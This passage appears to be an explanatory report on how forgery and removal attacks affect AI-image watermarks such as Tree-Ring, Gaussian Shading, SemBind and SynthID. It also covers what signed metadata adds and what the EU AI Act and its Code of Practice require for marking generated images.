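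An AUC does not measure a provider's error rate at a given threshold. An AUC of 0.98 could mean that 2% of genuine pictures score worse than every forgery. To catch every forgery, a provider would then have to reject 20,000 of every million genuine pictures. Edits can make genuine pictures even harder to tell from forgeries. In a separate test of 14 kinds of edit, most left genuine pictures close to their original latents, but noise and some other distortions spread the scores out.

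Lee and colleagues' detector also requires the provider to know the original latent, though they say that storing the original generation data for every picture is not feasible at scale. A provider could perhaps store a short random seed for each picture and rebuild the latent from it, but would still have to find the right seed, which is hard with Tree-Ring because the watermark does not identify the picture.

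They did not test an attacker who knows about the detector. They describe one such attack, which removes the watermark and then imprints it again, but left it out because it is slow and damages the picture. They expect the detector to catch it anyway. Their results give some reason for caution, because with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as both target and proxy, the cosine measure's AUC for imprinted Tree-Ring forgeries fell from 1.000 after 20 steps to 0.978 after 100. An attacker with a good proxy can apparently get closer to the original latent by optimising for longer.

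### Tying the watermark to the picture's content

Jain and colleagues suggested making the hidden message depend on what the picture shows, so that a copied watermark would not fit its new picture. *SemBind* turns this idea into a working defence. The provider trains a private neural network, the semantic masker, which turns a picture into a 1,024-bit code. The masker builds on DINOv2, a public model that summarises a picture's content as a list of numbers. It was trained on pictures made with about 96,000 prompts to produce similar codes for pictures from the same prompt, and codes that differ in about half their bits for pictures from different prompts.

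To make a watermarked picture, the provider first generates an ordinary draft from the user's prompt and computes its code. It repeats the code until there is one bit $\tilde m_i$ for each latent value, shuffles these bits with a secret key, and reverses the sign of every value whose bit is 1:

$$z^{\text{sem}}_{T,i}=(1-2\tilde m_i)\,z^{(w)}_{T,i}$$

The model generates the final picture from this altered latent. To check a picture, the provider computes a code from it, undoes the sign changes and reads the watermark as usual. This recovers nearly all the signs correctly if the picture shows what the draft showed. If it shows something unrelated, about half the signs are wrong and the message is lost. A setting called the mask ratio limits the sign changes to a fraction of the latent, which makes the watermark more robust but easier to forge.

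The table shows the share of forgeries that passed without and with SemBind. The reference images came from Stable Diffusion prompts, a collection of prompts written by users of image generators. The target and proxy models were both Stable Diffusion 2.1, imprinting ran for 150 steps, and the thresholds allowed one false acceptance in a million.

| Watermark | Imprinted, without | Imprinted, with | Reprompted, without | Reprompted, with |
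|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Gaussian Shading | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Pseudorandom code | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gaussian Shading++ | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.43 |

The pseudorandom-code watermark and Gaussian Shading++ used a mask ratio of one half, which helps explain why imprinting still worked on them fairly often.

Reprompting remained a serious threat. With MS-COCO captions as prompts, SemBind let through 6% of reprompted Gaussian Shading forgeries and 14% of Tree-Ring ones, but 25% for Gaussian Shading++ and 50% for the pseudorandom code, almost the same as on the Stable Diffusion prompts. The *SemBind* paper attributes the generally better results on MS-COCO to the training data, 88% of which came from that dataset. Codes for different Stable Diffusion prompts differ in only about 42% of their bits, so about 58% of the sign changes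 are still correct for an unrelated picture. Gaussian Shading's majority vote needs only slightly more than half the signs to be correct, which probably lets many forgeries through. A less accurate proxy removes this advantage, and when the target was FLUX.1, no reprompted Gaussian Shading forgery passed on the same kind of prompts.

All these forgeries showed something unrelated to the reference image. A forgery that keeps the original content and changes one important detail, such as adding a weapon to a picture of a crowd, is harder to detect because the masker is supposed to ignore small differences. For MS-COCO captions, two pictures generated separately from the same prompt differ in only about 73 of 1,024 bits, so reprompting with the original prompt, or one close to it, should still produce a forgery that passes. An attacker could also choose a reference image that already resembles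 the intended forgery.

The paper's appendix tests two attacks on the masker. In the first, the attacker trains a copy with the same data and method. Five maskers trained from different random starting points produced codes that differed in about half their bits, so a copy does not reveal the provider's code. In the second, the attacker pastes a harmless picture of a cat over the forgery to imitate the cat picture's code. This worked only when the cat picture filled about 90% of the forgery's width and height. Neither test covers an attacker who makes subtle pixel changes until DINOv2's summary of the forgery matches its summary of the reference image. Such an attacker would not need to know the code, because the masker would probably compute a similar code from a similar summary.

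SemBind makes Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading only slightly less robust. Averaged over six kinds of distortion, detection on Stable Diffusion prompts fell from 99.7% to 99.2% for Tree-Ring and from 99.8% to 99.3% for Gaussian Shading. Detection of the pseudorandom-code watermark fell further, from 99.5% to 94.0% on average and from 97% to 83% after median filtering, a kind of smoothing. SemBind also requires the provider to generate an extra picture for every request.

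Lee and colleagues' detector and SemBind both make the provider reject more pictures, so neither protects against removal. SemBind may make removal slightly easier, because an attacker can also break the watermark by changing the picture's code.

### Undetectable watermarks and signatures

The pseudorandom-code watermark of Gunn, Zhao and Song (2025) uses an error-correcting code to set the initial latent. The code's output looks random to anyone without the key, so even someone who has seen many watermarked images should be unable to tell them from unwatermarked ones.

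Together, the two defence papers suggest that this watermark gives little protection against forgery when the proxy model is closely related to the target, but resists forgery with more distant proxies. Lee and colleagues found that 97% of reprompted forgeries passed when target and proxy were both Stable Diffusion 2.1, but at most 12% passed when the models differed. (When both were Stable Diffusion 3, their table gives 95% and their text 53%.) In the *SemBind* tests, 94% passed on the Stable Diffusion prompts with version 1.5 as the proxy and version 2.1 as the target, but the original experiments had shown that these two versions are closely related.

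Lee and colleagues credit this resistance to the undetectable design, which they say prevents an accurate estimate of the latent. That is doubtful, because inversion uses no knowledge of the watermark and should work equally well on a latent that looks random. With fresh nonces, Gaussian Shading latents look random too, and attackers forge them easily. A likelier reason is that the code tolerates fewer errors than Gaussian Shading's 64-fold repetition. The scheme is also somewhat less robust to ordinary edits. Without SemBind, median filtering cut its detection rate on MS-COCO prompts to 91%, while Gaussian Shading stayed at 100%.

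Undetectability does not rule out forgery. An attacker can copy a latent without being able to read it, as with Gaussian Shading's encryption, and already knows that any picture from the provider's service carries the watermark.

A digital signature addresses copying more directly. It uses one key for signing and another for checking, so someone who can check a signature cannot create one. Tamim and colleagues describe MetaSeal, which marks each picture with a signature that depends on its content, so a signature moved to a different picture will not match. Designers of such a scheme still have to decide which changes count as different content, since the check should accept a compressed copy but reject one with an added weapon.

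## What the attacks mean for proving where an image came from

Müller and colleagues illustrate forgery with a photograph of the moon landing. A user called Alice asks a provider for a picture of a diving cat, and the picture carries a watermark with her identity number. An attacker copies that watermark onto the photograph. When the provider checks the photograph, it wrongly concludes that its model generated the image at Alice's request.

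Few people would believe that the moon landing photographs came from an image generator, because archives hold copies decades older than the technology. A photograph taken yesterday at a demonstration has no such history. If someone forged a watermark on it, anyone who wanted the public to dismiss it could point to the positive result from the provider's own detector.

Alice cannot easily prove that she did not make a picture, but the provider might be able to clear her. If it uses Gaussian Shading with a fresh nonce for every picture, the forged photograph will decrypt to her number only with the nonce from the diving cat picture. If the provider also kept a small copy of that picture, it could see that the forged photograph looks nothing like it. Forgery also helps guilty users, because someone who did make a harmful picture can claim that an attacker copied their watermark to frame them.

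Removing a watermark hides where an image came from but, unlike forgery, does not put the blame on an innocent user. Suppose Alice generates a fake photograph of a politician taking a bribe and removes the watermark. The check finds nothing, as it would with a camera photograph, and the provider cannot trace the picture to her. She could also have made an unmarked picture with a public model on her own computer, so removal mainly lets her use the provider's model, which may be better, without keeping its watermark.

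### What a false-positive rate promises

At a false-positive rate of one in a million, a platform that checks a billion ordinary photographs should expect about 1,000 chance errors, but a chance match on a single disputed photograph is very unlikely.

A watermark detector's false-positive rate only covers pictures that nobody has tampered with. Suppose a platform checks a billion ordinary photographs at a rate of one error in a million, so it wrongly accepts about 1,000. If attackers add 10,000 real photographs with forged watermarks and 9,000 of them pass, the platform wrongly accepts about 10,000 pictures, although a test on ordinary photographs would still show one error in a million. A very low rate makes an accidental match unlikely, but a matching picture could still be a forgery rather than one of the provider's own.

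Better statistics do not solve this. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the watermark that Google DeepMind developed for Google's AI-generated images. They distrust formulas that treat the bits read from an unmarked picture as fair coin tosses, because with many watermarks those bits are not. (Gaussian Shading's encryption largely avoids this problem.) They prefer to compare a picture's detection score with the scores of $n$ unmarked pictures. If $k$ of those score at least as high, the p-value is

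$$p=\frac{1+k}{n+1}$$

With $n$ unmarked pictures for comparison, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a provider that wants a false-positive rate of one in a million needs at least 999,999 of them. The guarantee on this rate doesn't cover forgeries, because it holds only if the picture under test resembles a random draw from the same kind of pictures as the comparison set.

### What a positive or negative result can support

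According to OpenAI's help page for its own checking tool, a match means that an OpenAI tool likely processed the picture. A match does not show how much of the picture that tool generated, who made the picture, or whether the tool only edited something a user had uploaded. A real photograph can therefore carry a genuine watermark after a small AI edit, without any attack.

Even when nothing suggests forgery, it can be hard to tell whether a positive result is correct. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted the images denied this. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

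A negative result is very weak evidence of where an image came from. OpenAI's help page lists several innocent explanations: the image may predate the watermark, it may come from an unsupported product, or compression and cropping may have damaged the mark. Another company's model may also have made the image. The fact-checkers at Lead Stories (2026) therefore treat a SynthID watermark as a very strong indicator of AI use and its absence as inconclusive.

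Forgery is a more serious failure than removal for anyone who uses watermark checks as evidence. Careful users already draw no conclusion when a check finds no watermark, so removal mainly deprives them of a warning. Forgery undermines the positive results they rely on.

### The watermarks that large services use

SynthID marks the finished picture instead of using the starting noise. One neural network slightly changes the pixels, and another checks for the change. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way.

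Gowal and colleagues chose this design mainly for practical reasons. A starting-noise watermark depends on the model that made the picture, so a company with many models and versions might have to run many detectors. Checking for one also requires inversion, which is slow, and the team expects checks to outnumber markings by several orders of magnitude. But their design changes the pixels, which can make a picture look worse. During development, they compared marked and unmarked versions side by side, aiming to make the two so similar that the marked one would be picked out only about half the time, as often as by guessing.

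In *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI announced in May that images from ChatGPT and its API would carry Google's SynthID watermark as well as signed metadata. Massin's *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2026) also names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as Google's partners.

None of these documents describes a watermark in the starting noise, and there is no public evidence that another large image service uses one, although companies do not always explain how their watermarks work. The experiments on Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading therefore do not directly test the main deployed systems. Imprinting and reprompting copy an image's starting noise, which SynthID's detector does not use.

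SynthID may still be vulnerable to forgery. Gowal and colleagues list both forgery and removal as threats and write that perfect security is impossible. They aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. They trained the system to make each mark depend on the picture's content, so that a mark copied from one picture should fail on another. However, *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) presents an attack that also needs only one marked picture and is meant to work against content-dependent watermarks.

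There is less evidence about SynthID itself. AI Directory reports that a developer published code that supposedly weakens the watermark or adds it to other pictures. Google disputes this and says the tool cannot reliably remove SynthID. These conflicting claims do not settle how easy forgery is. The University of Waterloo press release *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* says that a tool called UnMarker can remove any AI image watermark, even if the attacker does not know its design. Nobody can test every watermark, so this claim may be too broad, but the attack does not depend on the starting noise.

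Public checking tools may also help attackers. Google opened its SynthID detector worldwide on 7 October 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*), and OpenAI also offers a public tool. Unlike the attacker in the original experiments, someone with a public detector can test several versions of an image and publish only one that passes. Limits on the number of checks slow this down, but an attack that often succeeds needs only a few checks.

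### What signed metadata adds

Many companies also attach a signed record to their pictures. The common standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and users often see the records labeled Content Credentials. The software computes a hash, a short string that changes if the content changes, and puts it in a record with details such as the tool and the date. The company signs the record, and anyone can later check the signature and recompute the hash.

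If an attacker moves Alice's record from the diving cat to the moon landing, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. The starting-noise watermarks have no such link to the finished picture. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes reprompting as a replay of the watermark signal.

Signed metadata is easy to lose. Taking a screenshot or converting the file can remove it, often by accident, and someone who wants to hide a picture's origin can delete the metadata deliberately.

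OpenAI presents metadata and watermarks as complementary because metadata carries detailed information and a watermark may survive when the metadata is gone. Using both compensates for accidental loss of the metadata and makes deliberate removal harder, since an attacker has to remove both. Whether it also helps against forgery depends on how the checker combines the two signals.

If a checker accepts either a watermark or a valid record from the provider as evidence that an image was generated, a forger only has to copy the watermark onto a photograph. The missing record does not expose the forgery, because a screenshot of a generated image also lacks one. If the checker requires both signals, copying the watermark is not enough, but every screenshot of a generated image passes as unmarked. OpenAI's tool reports a match when it finds either signal. A checker can at least show which signal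 it found, so that users can give less weight to a watermark alone.

Signatures on real photographs are a better way to counter forgery. Camera manufacturers and news organisations also use the C2PA standard. A photographer whose picture later turns up with a forged watermark could produce the original file with a valid signature from the camera. This works only if the camera signs its pictures and the photographer has kept the file. The signature also doesn't show whether the scene was staged.

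Gowal and colleagues suggest that the provider also store a fingerprint of each picture it generates, which is a short numerical summary that stays similar after ordinary edits. The provider would accept a picture only if it had the right watermark and matched a stored fingerprint. It would reject the forged moon landing because it never generated anything like it. Fingerprints could also help find generated pictures whose watermarks have been removed, if they still look much the same. But storage is expensive, and false matches increase as the database grows. Gowal and colleagues therefore expect providers to delete fingerprints after a time, and the safeguard would then stop working for those pictures.

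### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable format and to make them detectable as artificial. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". According to the European Commission's questions and answers, the duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

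The article does not mention forgery. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code written by independent experts. Google and OpenAI have signed it. For images, the code generally requires two layers of marking: digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Fingerprinting is optional and cannot serve as a substitute.

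The code addresses forgery. Signatories must use marking and detection methods that together keep working under both ordinary edits and deliberate attacks, as far as technically feasible and in line with the state of the art. They must also assess how well the methods resist deliberate attacks, including copying and removal. The assessment should measure whether the system can detect that someone has altered a mark to "misrepresent the origin of the content". The code sets no maximum success rate for attackers, and each company chooses which attacks are plausible enough to test. Companies can use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist, and testing by outside experts is optional.

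A watermark that is easy to forge might therefore still comply. The code judges all of a company's marking methods together, so strong signed metadata could make up for a weak watermark. It also accepts watermarks that a model adds during generation, and encourages companies that supply models to others to build them in. Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading are both watermarks of this kind, so the attacks on them could matter more if providers start building them in.

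The code also requires free detection tools, which must be open to the public if the public may see the content. These tools let newsrooms check pictures themselves, but they also let attackers test forgeries. To counter this, the code encourages rate limits and other security measures.

Neither Article 50(2) nor the code requires a watermark to identify the user. OpenAI says its provenance signals contain no details about the user or the prompt, so a forged copy would not identify Alice. A forged mark could still make a real photograph look AI-generated.

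### The researchers' conclusion and the replies

Müller and colleagues conclude that their attacks expose "fundamental issues" in using watermarks like Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading in practice, and that these watermarks need fundamental improvements. They argue that enough forgeries succeed to discredit even Tree-Ring on FLUX.1, where most failed. Their argument is reasonable if the provider treats a match as proof, because an attacker can try again with other pictures.

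Ruhr University Bochum's public statement, *Security vulnerability in AI image recognition*, goes further, quoting Müller as saying that the work "calls into question how we can securely label and authenticate AI-generated content". The experiments support this for starting-noise watermarks, but they did not cover signed metadata or SynthID. The statement also describes the visible impact of a forgery as virtually nil. The paper's corrected peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 decibels after 150 steps does not fit that description, although Müller and colleagues attribute the low figure to shifted edges, which a viewer without the original might not notice.

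The statement, which followed the paper's presentation at a conference in June 2025, also said that no effective defences existed. Researchers have since proposed some, including *SemBind* and Lee and colleagues' forgery detector, but both have limitations and neither prevents removal.

Müller and colleagues recommend using their attacks to audit the security of semantic watermarks. Their code is public, so a provider that wants to hide a watermark in the starting noise can try to forge it before releasing the model.
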